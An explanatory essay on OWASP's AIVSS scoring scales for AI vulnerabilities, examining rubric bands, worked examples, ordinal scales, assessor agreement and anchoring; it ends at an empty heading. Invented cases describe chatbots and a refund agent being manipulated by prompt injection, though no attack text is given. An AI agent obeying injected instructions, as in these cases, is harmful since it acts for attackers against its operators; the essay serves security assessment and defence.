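# Ordinal 0-to-1 Vulnerability Scales for AI Threats and the Anchoring of Scores to Example Cases

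## The 0-to-1 vulnerability scale and the terms needed to judge it

On a 0-to-1 vulnerability scale, an assessor, who may be a person or a language model, scores each possible weakness in an AI system from 0 for no known weakness to 1 for the worst case. A set of written criteria, called a rubric, guides the choice and divides the scale into bands, which are named ranges such as 0.1 to 0.3 for "low vulnerability". Rubrics usually also include worked examples, which are short descriptions of a system, each with the score the rubric's writers think it deserves. The examples are meant to make the assessor's judgement more consistent, but they may also bias it, because estimates tend to move towards a number the judge has just seen. Psychologists call this tendency the anchoring effect.

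The fullest scheme of this kind is the early version of the *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. This version's rubric has 39 items, from data encryption to human oversight, all with the same layout. The item "Model Manipulation" covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

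| Score | General label | What the assessor should find | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No known vulnerability | Provable resistance to prompt injection and similar attacks | 0.0: a formal proof of resistance to prompt injection |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Low | Strong defences that make the model hard to manipulate | 0.2: input filtering, adversarial training and output validation together |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Medium | Some defences, though manipulation works with some effort | 0.5: basic input sanitization that carefully written prompts still get past |
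| 0.7 to 1.0 | Critical/high | Few or no defences and high vulnerability | 0.8: prompt injection manipulates the model easily |

Suppose a company's chatbot strips suspicious phrases from incoming messages, but a patient attacker can still get around the filter. This case fits the medium band and almost exactly matches the example at 0.5, so the assessor scores it 0.5, though 0.4 or 0.6 would fit the band just as well. In all 39 items, the first three examples are scored 0.0, 0.2 and 0.5. The fourth is scored 0.8 in 28 items and 0.9 in the other 11, and OWASP gives no reason for the difference.

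### From a proposal to version 0.8

The scheme began as a proposal by Ken Huang, who now co-leads the OWASP project. It was public by 4 December 2024, when the security company Adversa AI included an entry on it in its newsletter, *Towards Secure AI Week 48* (2024). The code repository, Huang's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System* (2024), included two small calculators. In the first, the user picks from a menu for ordinary software security questions, such as whether an attack works over a network, but types any decimal from 0.0 to 1.0 for model robustness and four other AI-specific metrics. The second replaces the typed decimal with a menu of five steps, from "Very Low" at 0.20 to "Very High" at 1.00. Because higher numbers raise the vulnerability score, an assessor who takes "Very High" model robustness literally gives the most robust model the worst score. The heading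 of OWASP's rubric specifies that a higher score is more severe.

OWASP's repository dates from 27 April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code. Version 0.5 followed on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's catalogue entry, *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). Huang's *Decoding the Future of AI Security* presented version 0.5 as the initial release, so the older rubric has no version number and can be called "early AIVSS".

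Version 0.5 dropped the bands. Its assessors score ten properties of an AI agent (a system that plans and acts through software tools), such as autonomy and memory. Each property gets 0.0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1.0 if it is full. OWASP calls the three-point scale a pragmatic decision to improve repeatability and reduce ambiguity for assessors. This was a design judgement rather than the result of a trial, but it suggests the project's leaders had come to doubt the finer scale. The old item rated how well a system resists an attack, while the new factors rate how much an agent's powers could add to the harm once an attack works.

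Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. Version 0.8 incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5 and keeps the three-point scale for what OWASP now calls amplification factors. For autonomy, an agent scores 0.0 if a human is always in the loop, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical or test settings, and 1.0 if it acts alone in production or critical systems.

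In the version 0.5 document, OWASP planned to publish version 1.0 "in the near future". In November 2025 the framework was still a draft, with version 1.0 due in 2026, according to the blog post *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025). As of early December 2026, version 0.8 still appears to be the latest.

The bands are gone, but OWASP still uses hand-chosen fractions. In version 0.8, the assessor multiplies the score by 1.00, 0.83 or 0.67 depending on how strong the system's defences are. OWASP calls 0.67 a "provisional anchor" based on consensus among the designers. CORTEX, a layered risk-scoring framework for AI systems in operation, also uses hand-chosen fractions.

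### CVSS, the model that AIVSS copies

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard severity score for software flaws. Huang calls it the "universal language" of application security in *CVSS Was Built for Code, Not AI Agents*. The assessor answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, called metrics, by choosing from short lists. The questions include whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network or needs physical access to the machine, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to click on something. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, with four severity levels: low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 to 10.0). In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed weight, such as 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that needs physical access. OWASP explains that for version 4.0, experts instead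 sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups and gave each group a score. The calculator subtracts a little from that score when a flaw is milder than the worst case in its group.

Early AIVSS takes its 0-to-10 range, its severity levels and the weights for its opening questions from CVSS 3.1. For its AI-specific items, however, the assessor chooses the number directly. A CVSS assessor chooses a word, such as "network", and the standard assigns the number, in this case 0.85. Two assessors who choose the same word therefore get the same number, and if they choose different words, they disagree about something they can check. The CVSS numbers also rest on expert opinion, but a small group formed that opinion once for all assessors.

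The CVSS pattern remains popular for rating AI. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the criteria are the capability a jailbreak unlocks, its scope and how easily someone can deploy it.

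Early AIVSS uses the word "critical" on both of its scales, for item scores of 0.7 to 1.0 and for final scores of 9.0 to 10.0. Using "band" for ranges of item scores and "severity level" for ranges of final scores helps avoid confusion. If every item scores 0.8, the final score can still be far from 8.0, because the formula multiplies the AI-specific scores together before it adds the other parts.

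### Vulnerability, severity and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) defines an AI vulnerability in nearly the same way, as a weakness in an AI system that a third party could exploit. Odd behaviour alone is not a vulnerability. Microsoft (2023) does not count inserting text into a prompt as a vulnerability unless the text contains instructions that make the model depart from its intended behaviour.

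Severity is how bad the result is when someone exploits the weakness. In Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, the severity of a prompt injection depends on its security impact, and Microsoft also considers how easy the attack is. The same injected sentence might make a recipe chatbot talk nonsense but make an email assistant forward its owner's private messages to a stranger. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the owner of a particular system stands to lose. A severe flaw in a machine that no attacker can reach may carry very little risk.

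Early AIVSS does not separate vulnerability, severity and risk. Its bands have names like "low vulnerability", the heading above them equates a higher score with greater severity, and the final levels appear under the title "Risk Categories". As a result, two assessors can agree on the facts and still give very different scores. If the recipe chatbot is easy to hijack but a hijacker can achieve almost nothing with it, one assessor might score how easily the attack works and give 0.8, while another scores what the attack can achieve and gives 0.2.

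### What the distance between two scores means

Even when two assessors have the same quantity in mind, their scores may carry less information than they seem to. "On the Theory of Scales of Measurement", a 1946 article in *Science* by the psychologist S. S. Stevens, sets out the standard account of this. Stevens sorted scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. In a race, for example, the winner may finish ten minutes ahead of the runner-up, who finishes half a second ahead of third place, but the places are still 1, 2 and 3. Any other numbers in the same order would do equally well. On an interval scale, equal differences in number also stand for equal differences in the quantity measured. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, since the step from 10 to 15 degrees is the same size as the step from 20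 to 25. Converting the temperatures to Fahrenheit keeps those steps equal, but stretching only the top half of the scale would not.

(Stevens had two further types. Nominal scales use numbers as mere names, like those on football shirts. Ratio scales, such as length, have a true zero as well as equal steps, so that "twice as much" makes sense.)

The early AIVSS bands are ordinal, running from strong defences to some defences to none. The examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are numerically evenly spaced, but the rubric doesn't establish that moving from 0.2 to 0.5 means losing as much security as moving from 0.5 to 0.8. Score differences within a band have even less basis, because no criterion separates a 0.7 from a 0.9.

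This matters when someone averages the scores. Suppose system A scores 0.2 on prompt injection and 0.8 on data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, while system B matches the 0.5 example on both. Both systems average 0.5. If OWASP had printed the same medium examples beside 0.6, system B would average 0.6 and look worse than A. If it had printed them beside 0.4, B would look better. Both 0.4 and 0.6 lie inside the medium band and keep the examples in the same order, so the ranking of the two systems depends on a choice that the rubric's wording does not settle.

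OWASP later accepted the point, at least for final scores. In version 0.8, it warns that AIVSS scores "are not interval data", that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same change in real-world impact as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and that scores should not be averaged across findings. It advises treating a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. The warning is sound, but OWASP uses the word "ordinal" more loosely than Stevens did. It explains the term by saying that its formula can rank findings in a different order from their CVSS scores, which is true but has nothing to do with the type of scale.

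### Agreement, validity and calibration

A score can be good in several ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. Agreement is how closely different assessors, or one assessor on two occasions, score the same case. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Calibration is how closely scores match how often the event occurs, and it applies only when people read the scores as probabilities.

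An invented case shows how the first two differ. Three assessors examine a bank's chatbot whose documentation lists an input filter, adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) and output validation. The rubric lists that combination beside 0.2, so all three give the chatbot 0.2. A test team then sends it 200 prompt injections, and it obeys 150 of them. Its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under the stated test conditions, is 75%. The assessors agreed perfectly, but their score was wrong because 0.2 is for a model that is difficult to manipulate. They had counted the listed defences, which did not stop most of the attacks. A fourth assessor with the same documents would very likely have given 0.2 as well, so adding assessors would only have made the wrong score look better supported.

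Disagreement between assessors is more informative than agreement. If two assessors interpret the scale the same way but score the same system 0.2 and 0.8, at least one of them is wrong, and this is clear even without a test. A rubric that produces wide disagreement therefore cannot be relied on to give valid scores from a single assessor. Close agreement removes that objection, but establishing validity still requires evidence from outside the rubric. Huang seems to have recognized this early, since the 2024 repository lists "validation studies" among its requested contributions.

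Calibration requires more than ranking systems correctly. Suppose that attacks succeed 1% of the time against systems scored 0.2, 6% of the time at 0.5 and 30% at 0.8. The scores rank the systems correctly, but anyone who reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of a successful attack is badly misled. An assessor can also be well calibrated overall without ranking systems at all. If the average attack success rate across a hundred systems is 30%, giving every system 0.3 achieves this but doesn't help their owners decide which to fix first. Poor calibration would mean that readers cannot take 0.2 to mean that one attack in five succeeds, but it would not by itself show that an assessor had misused the rubric, because OWASP never defines the early item scores as probabilities.

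In version 0.8, OWASP uses the word in another sense when it promises "empirical calibration" of the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences. There it means adjusting the multiplier as organisations report how well their defences work. This could make the final scores more accurate, but they would still not be probabilities.

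## What "low", "medium" and "critical" say about a system

An assessor using early AIVSS starts with a description of a system and looks for the band that fits it. In an invented example, a furniture shop's customer-service agent reads emails, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. An input filter blocks messages that resemble known prompt injections, and a separate program checks every reply and refund against the shop's policy before it goes out. The model has had no adversarial training. An engineer spends an afternoon trying to trick the agent into undeserved refunds, and 2 of 40 attempts succeed.

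Two assessors, Ana and Ben, score the agent on the prompt-injection item. Ana gives it 0.3. OWASP introduces the controls in the low band with "e.g.", so she reads input filtering, adversarial training and output validation as examples rather than a checklist. The agent lacks only adversarial training, and 38 of 40 attempts failed, which suggests that it is difficult to manipulate. Ana also does not want to count the missing training twice, because the rubric has a separate "Adversarial Training" item, where a model with none matches the worked example at 0.8.

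Ben gives the agent 0.5. The worked example at 0.2 has all three controls and this agent lacks one, so Ben concludes it has "some defenses" rather than strong ones. The engineer also got two refunds in an afternoon, which fits the medium band's description of a model that an attacker can manipulate "with some effort".

Both scores are defensible. Ana and Ben agree on every fact about the agent. Their disagreement comes from the wording of the rubric, so inspecting the agent more closely would not settle who is right.

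### "Some", "strong" and "most known"

The general descriptions of the bands use words of degree without quantifying them. A low score allows "some minor weaknesses" and a medium score means that "significant weaknesses remain", but OWASP doesn't explain how to tell a minor weakness from a significant one, so Ana can call the missing training minor while Ben calls it significant.

Sometimes two bands describe the same system. The item "Evasion Resistance" covers attacks that alter an input slightly, such as a few pixels of a photograph, so that a model misreads it. A model in the low band is "robust to most known evasion attacks", while one in the medium band is "susceptible to some". A model that withstands eight of ten known attacks fits both descriptions.

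"Most known" also depends on who does the scoring. An assessor who knows of four attacks, all of which the model withstands, will score the same model better than a colleague who knows of ten. The score can also become outdated as researchers publish new attacks. A dated list of attacks and a minimum number to withstand would fix both problems, but the list would have to be updated.

"Strong" is no clearer. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries. For this threat, OWASP lists watermarking (hidden marks that help an owner recognise a copy) as an example of a strong defence in the low band. It also lists watermarking in the medium band, as one of "some measures" that a determined attacker can overcome. An assessor who knows only that the model has a watermark cannot choose between the two bands.

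### Bundled controls

Ana and Ben also have difficulty because the low band describes several controls together. Three controls, each present or absent, can be combined in eight ways. On the prompt-injection item, a system with all three or none has an obvious place, and a system with only a simple filter probably belongs in the medium band. The other five combinations, including the furniture shop's, have no obvious place.

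The item on data confidentiality has the same gap. Its low band requires strong encryption, strict access controls and good key management, while its medium band describes basic access controls without encryption. A company that encrypts all its data but lets every employee use the key falls between the two.

A short rule would settle most of these cases. OWASP could have required all the listed controls for a low score, required any two of them, or based the score on the weakest control. Ana is right about the furniture shop if any two controls are enough, but Ben is right if all are required. Without a rule, each assessor has to make one up, probably without noticing, and readers can't tell from the final score which rule the assessor used.

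### Installed defences and ease of attack

Most bands in the prompt-injection item describe both which defences a system has and how easily an attacker can manipulate it. This works as long as more defences mean fewer successful attacks. The bank's chatbot in the earlier example had all three listed controls but still followed 75% of the injections, so it fitted only the part of the low band's description that covers defences. A chatbot that can only choose among five prewritten answers may have no filter at all, which matches the "no or minimal defenses" of the worst band, yet be as hard to manipulate as a system in the best one.

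Listing controls is practical because an assessor can find them in a system's documentation within an hour, while a proper attack test takes time and skill. Controls are therefore reasonable evidence when nobody has tested the system. The rubric has no instruction for cases where controls and test results conflict. Letting test results override controls would be the natural choice, because the score is supposed to measure vulnerability.

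Other items don't measure ease of attack. Under "Robustness Certification", the worked example at 0.8 is a model that nobody has tested against adversarial examples, though it might be very robust. Here 0.8 means that the owner doesn't know how robust the model is, whereas 0.8 for prompt injection means that attacks work easily. The item on data confidentiality also takes into account how sensitive the data is. Its worst band is for highly sensitive data with little or no protection, so unprotected public weather records fit none of its bands.

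### The ends of the scale and the gaps between bands

OWASP's general description of a 0.0 score covers both "no known vulnerability" and "a formally proven resistance". A formal proof rules out a defined class of attacks, while a system may have no known vulnerability simply because nobody has looked for one. When the furniture shop launched its agent, before the engineer's afternoon of testing, the agent had no known vulnerability and could have scored 0.0 under the general description. The prompt-injection item is stricter and reserves 0.0 for provable resistance. OWASP does not explain which description takes priority. An assessor would be wise to follow the stricter one, since the general one could give a perfect score to a system that nobody has tested.

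At the top of the scale, "critical" and "high" share the band from 0.7 to 1.0, even though OWASP separates them in the final severity levels. A user who wants to fix the critical weaknesses first cannot identify them from the item scores. Multiplying an item score by ten and looking up the final severity level gives odd results that OWASP probably did not intend. The worst example for accountability, a system where it is unclear who is responsible for mistakes, has a score of 0.9 and would become critical, while the worst example for prompt injection, a model that attackers manipulate easily, has 0.8 and would only be high.

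There are also gaps between the bands, from 0.0 to 0.1, from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.7. They do no harm while assessors use one decimal place, but OWASP's own sample assessment averages item scores. It contains nine scores for threats to language models in the cloud:

0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7

The nine scores add up to 5.8, so the average is 0.64, which falls between the medium and critical/high bands. Rounding to 0.6 would make the result medium, although five of the scores are critical/high. The gap between the bands does not affect the calculation, because the formula uses the number and not the band's name, but it matters to a reader who wants to know in words how vulnerable the system is.

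### Four readings of 0.8

Some people who see a score have never read the rubric. They may interpret a score of 0.8 for prompt injection in at least four ways.

| Reading | What 0.8 would mean | What a user could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rank label | The system belongs in the worst group | It is more vulnerable on this item than a system in the medium band |
| Point on an index | The system is at 0.8 on a scale with equal steps | Moving from 0.8 to 0.5 improves security as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.2 |
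| Probability of a successful attack | An attack under stated conditions succeeds 80% of the time | About 80 of the next 100 such attacks will succeed |
| Share of controls missing | The system lacks four of every five controls on a fixed list | Most of the installation work remains, whatever effect it will have |

The furniture shop's agent gets a different score under each reading. As a probability, its score would be 0.05, because 2 of the 40 attacks succeeded. As the share of controls that are missing, it would be 0.33, because the agent lacks one of the three. That value falls in the gap between low and medium. As a rank label, it is 0.3 or 0.5, depending on whether Ana or Ben assigns it.

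How the scores are interpreted can also change a decision. Suppose a company can afford either to improve one chatbot from 0.8 to 0.5 or to improve two others from 0.5 to 0.3 each. If the scores are an index, the second option is better, because two improvements of 0.2 add up to more than one of 0.3. It is also better if the scores are probabilities and all the chatbots face the same number of attacks, because it would prevent more successful attacks. If the scores are rank labels, the improvements can't be meaningfully added, and the company might sensibly start with the chatbot in the worst group.

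The bands are ordinal, so their wording supports reading a score only as a rank. A probability would need a unit, such as one attempt or a month of attempts, and the bands give none. Scores also can't be shares of controls, since a list of three controls can produce 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 but never 0.8. OWASP nevertheless treats the scores as amounts that can be averaged and multiplied.

### Experiments on how people read verbal categories

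Psychologists have studied a similar problem in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the evidence on climate change for governments, gives official numerical meanings to the words it uses for likelihood. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood words as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers around the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences from the 2007 IPCC report, four of them with the likelihood word changed. For each sentence, participants estimated the intended probability, as well as the lowest and highest probabilities that could have been intended. One group saw only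 the words. A second could click a button to open the official table. A third saw the official numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the text gave only words, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official ranges, compared with 41% when it gave numbers beside the words. With the numbers, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17% instead of 33%, closer to the official meaning but still outside it. The table that participants could open with a button helped much less. Only 6% of those who could open it gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%.

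When the text gave no numbers, 64% of participants reversed the intended order of the terms at least once, and 50% still did when numbers were included. So people may disagree even on the order of verbal categories, and an ordinal scale like early AIVSS needs at least a shared order. Each participant was also fairly consistent from sentence to sentence, but different participants gave very different numbers. An assessor who always uses "strong" in the same way may therefore not realize that a colleague uses it differently.

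The same pattern appeared outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a later survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

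The awkward official ranges were partly to blame for readers' misreadings. Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, pointed out that the table left it unclear whether "likely" stopped at 90% or ran to 100%. The IPCC later confirmed that it runs to 100%, so a "very likely" event is also "likely", which the researchers suspected most people would find confusing. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) instead built definitions from the way people already use the words, dividing the range from 0 to 1 into four intervals with no gaps or overlaps. According to Budescu, they set the boundaries using American responses and tested them on the British and Australian samples, where about 40% of readings matched the new definitions and 26% matched the IPCC's.

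Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, repeated the experiment in a different field with 924 people, about half of them Australian. They used sentences from American intelligence reports and the US intelligence community's official probability ranges, which do not overlap. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range.

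| How participants could see the official range | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% |
| In a box that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. A scoring form should therefore print each criterion beside the box where the assessor enters the number. The early AIVSS rubric is one long document, so an assessor who fills in a separate spreadsheet may well work from memory.

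These experiments apply only partly to early AIVSS, because most of the participants were members of the public interpreting somebody else's sentence, while an assessor has a system to examine and a paragraph of criteria. Expertise may not help much, however. Harris, Jenkins and colleagues (2022) compared how ear, nose and throat surgeons and laypeople interpreted expressions such as "high risk" and found considerable variability in both groups.

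A more important difference is that 90% has a meaning of its own, so it can clarify "very likely" for a reader. Early AIVSS also puts numbers beside its words, but the range 0.4 to 0.6 has no such meaning and cannot clarify "medium". It helps an assessor who has already settled on "medium" to write an acceptable number, but it would not have helped Ana and Ben, who disagreed about whether the word applied. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, warn that even true probability ranges do not remove the imprecision of the words.

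In the 2009 experiment, some events were vague as well as their likelihoods. Participants gave "likely" a higher value in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights", which has no exact definition, than in one about a specific rise in sea level. Budescu and colleagues noted that other differences between the sentences might explain this, but still advised authors to define events as precisely as possible. The prompt-injection item has the same weakness, because OWASP does not define what counts as manipulating a model. If a customer gets the furniture shop's agent to write a rude poem but not to issue an undeserved refund, assessors may disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

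### Three-point definitions in AIVSS 0.8

In version 0.8, OWASP defines each of the three possible scores separately for all ten amplification factors. In shortened form the definitions are:

| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human is always in the loop | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | Read-only tools or none | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority |
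| Language | Takes only structured inputs | Uses ordinary language for questions, not actions | Ordinary language directly drives its plans and tools |
| Context | Uses no information about its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation and strict guardrails | High variation and weak guardrails |
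| Opacity | Full records of its decisions | Partial records | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory for one session | Memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed identity | Limited changes, such as one identity per tool | Takes on roles freely or crosses between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
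| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write or run code |

Some of these are much easier to apply than the old bands. For persistence, OWASP describes 0.5 as "Ephemeral/session-based memory only" and 1.0 as "Long-term memory (Vector DB) persists across sessions". (A vector database stores text so that a program can search it by meaning.) Ana and Ben will both give the furniture shop's agent 0.5 if it forgets each conversation when it ends, and 1.0 if it keeps notes on customers for their next visit. They can check this in the agent's design, much as a CVSS assessor can check whether an attack works over a network.

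The new scale also removes several of the old ambiguities. Assessors no longer have to choose between 0.4 and 0.6 within a band, and an individual factor score cannot fall in a gap between bands. A score of 0.0 now means that the agent lacks a property, whereas before it could mean either that a system had been proved safe or that nobody had checked. The words "high" and "critical" appear only in the final severity levels. Where OWASP uses "or", as in the top score for self-modification, any one of the listed abilities is enough.

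The factor for tools is less clearly defined. A score of 0.5 means "Mixed read/write, but heavily scoped/allowlisted", so the agent can use only approved functions within set limits. This fits the furniture shop's agent well, with its $100 refunds, although "heavily" is as vague as "strong" was. A score of 1.0 means "Broad, high-authority tools (Cloud, CI/CD, SQL, OT)". SQL is the standard language for querying databases. An agent that can run SQL queries over a company's whole customer database but cannot change anything fits 1.0 because it has SQL, and also fits 0.0, which is defined as having only read-only tools. Two careful assessors could therefore give it scores at opposite ends of the scale.

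Other parts of the table still bundle conditions together and leave gaps between scores. An agent with highly variable behaviour and strict guardrails matches neither 0.5 nor 1.0 for non-determinism. An agent that works with five known partners in a fixed sequence has too many partners for 0.5 and may be too simple for 1.0. In such cases, assessors can fall back on OWASP's general definition of 0.5, a characteristic that is "present but constrained or limited". But if they still disagree, their scores differ by at least 0.5 on this coarser scale, whereas on the old scale they might have differed by 0.1 over a borderline case.

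Ana and Ben's original dispute continues, now over the multiplier for defences. OWASP counts defences as partial, with a multiplier of 0.83, if they are incomplete, not reliably enforceable or not validated under realistic conditions. The shop's filter and output checks fit that definition. But OWASP also tells assessors to assume weak defences, with a multiplier of 1.00, unless they can demonstrate "effective, validated mitigations", and an afternoon of testing by one engineer may not be enough for that. Ana can therefore follow the definition and choose 0.83, while Ben can follow the default and choose 1.00. If a weakness scores 9.0 before this step, Ana's final score is 7.5, which is high, and Ben's is 9.0, which is critical.

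## How a worked example changes the score an assessor gives

Ana and Ben had the same worked examples when they scored the furniture shop's agent, which falls between the cases at 0.2 and 0.5. Examples can influence a judgement like this in two different ways, and psychologists use the word "anchor" for both.

A worked example is intended to show what a score means. A score of 0.5 has no meaning of its own here, so the rubric has to describe a case that defines it. An assessor who chooses 0.5 because a system resembles that case is using the rubric correctly. The example also has an unintended influence, the anchoring effect, which pulls the assessor's score toward a number they have just seen.

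A completed form doesn't show whether an assessor followed the examples as instructed or was anchored by them. One could test this by changing an example that should not affect the score in question. Suppose OWASP raised the worst prompt-injection example from 0.8 to 1.0, which is still in the critical/high band. An assessor who then gives easily manipulated models 1.0 is following instructions. If she also raises the furniture shop's agent from 0.4 to 0.5, the new number has probably anchored her, because the examples on either side of that agent, at 0.2 and 0.5, have not changed.

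### How psychologists build scales from examples

Employers faced the problem of vague rating scales long before AI developers did. A supervisor who rates an employee's "initiative" from 1 to 7 has to decide what a 5 means, and another supervisor may decide differently. "Retranslation of Expectations", a 1963 article by Patricia Cain Smith and L. M. Kendall in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, proposed putting short descriptions of actual behaviour beside the numbers. Psychologists call the result a behaviourally anchored rating scale. It looks much like an item in early AIVSS, but its method of choosing examples is far more demanding.

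Holmgren (1981), in *The Development of Two Performance Appraisal Systems for Firefighters*, built such a scale with 220 firefighters and officers in a large Midwestern city. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. People who know the job write down specific incidents of good and bad work.
2. The developers group the incidents into about ten aspects of the job and define each aspect. (Holmgren defined the aspects before collecting the incidents, to save time.)
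3. People who know the job read the incidents without the grouping and match each one to an aspect. The developers keep the incidents that readers match most consistently. This is the "retranslation" of Smith and Kendall's title, by analogy with checking a translation by translating it back.
4. Judges give each incident a value, usually from 1 to 7. The developers keep those with a small standard deviation, which means that the judges' values lie close together.
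5. The developers print the surviving incidents beside the values the judges gave them.

An invented case shows why the fourth step matters. Eight security engineers score two possible examples for the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. For a chatbot with a basic input filter, six choose 0.5, one chooses 0.4 and one chooses 0.6. For a chatbot that checks its replies but not its inputs, they choose 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The scores for each chatbot average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.19 for the second. If the scale used the second chatbot as its example of 0.5, it would give assessors a score that six of the eight engineers did not choose.

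The procedure takes a lot of work. The psychologist John Flanagan and colleagues analysed more than 3,000 incidents when they used the incident method to describe the work of military officers, according to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991). It does not always need this much work. For *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales for Evaluating Structured Interview* (2017), Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues recruited 68 people online to answer 12 job-interview questions and found their answers good enough to build scales from.

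OWASP describes no step in the early rubric for collecting cases, sorting them back or having judges score them. The contributors' guide to the original proposal, which OWASP later took over, invited people to add "use cases and examples", but that covers only the first step. Users cannot tell whether the 0.2 beside a well-defended model is a value on which several experts agreed independently or the first number that one writer typed.

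The sorting step alone would have caught some weak examples. "Model Extraction" and "Model Stealing" have word-for-word the same worst-case example, in which an attacker copies a model through many queries. Readers matching that example to an item would have had to guess between the two.

OWASP's designers reached a consensus on the 0.67 multiplier in version 0.8. This resembles the fourth step, but the consensus is weaker evidence if the designers discussed the number before each wrote down their own. Discussion hides the spread of opinion that the standard deviation is meant to measure.

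### Whether the examples improve agreement

Decades of research on employee ratings give only modest support to the idea that examples help assessors agree. The National Research Council found a consensus among several reviews that the format of a scale has very little effect on the quality of ratings, provided that the developers clearly define what raters are judging and what the points mean. The reviews may understate the value of Smith and Kendall's procedure. In some of the comparisons, researchers had used it to choose the aspects of the job for both scales, so they were comparing only two ways of presenting its results.

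Holmgren cites an earlier review that listed four studies in favour of behaviourally anchored scales and six that found no consistent advantage. Donald Schwab and colleagues suspected that many of the disappointing results came from researchers skipping parts of the procedure. If they were right, early AIVSS will probably produce disappointing results too, since its writers don't report following any of the procedure.

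The results are better in job interviews. According to Kell and colleagues, interviewers who use these scales give more reliable and less biased ratings and predict later performance better. But interviewers ask every candidate the same questions and can compare each answer with example answers to that question, whereas an AIVSS assessor has to apply one generic sentence to systems as different as a medical image classifier and a shop's refund agent.

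Examples also work less well outside the setting they were written for. Borman and Vallon (1974), in *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, had pairs of supervisors in two large hospitals rate their nurses on Smith and Kendall's scale, which other people had developed elsewhere, and on a simpler scale with only numbers. The supervisors agreed slightly more when they had the examples, but on the simpler scale they rated less generously and distinguished better between good and bad nurses. Borman and Vallon suggested this was because the supervisors had played no part in writing the examples and some of the examples did not suit their hospitals. Most AIVSS assessors are in the same position. A company that rents its language model from a large developer cannot carry out adversarial training itself, so the 0.2 example for prompt injection may describe something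 it cannot do.

Holmgren's trial suggests that the example case may be more useful than the number beside it. Holmgren used the same pool of incidents to make a second form with no visible numbers. Officers read the incidents in random order and marked whether a firefighter performed better than, the same as or worse than each one, and a formula converted the marks into a score. Among about 250 firefighters and officers, this form was more reliable and valid than the numbered scale, and raters preferred it, though Holmgren recommended neither form without revision. Reliability here mostly meant consistency between the parts of one form. Frank Saal and Frank Landy compared the two formats for police officers in 1977 and found that different raters agreed more closely on the numbered scale, although a poor method of scoring the other form may have contributed.

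The number of values an assessor can choose from also affects reliability. A 1980 review by Landy and James Farr, which the National Research Council cites, found that reliability did not improve with more than five rating categories and fell with fewer than three or more than nine. An assessor who scores to one decimal place in early AIVSS has eleven values, while version 0.8 has three, the fewest a scale can have before reliability falls.

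### When an example misrepresents the case

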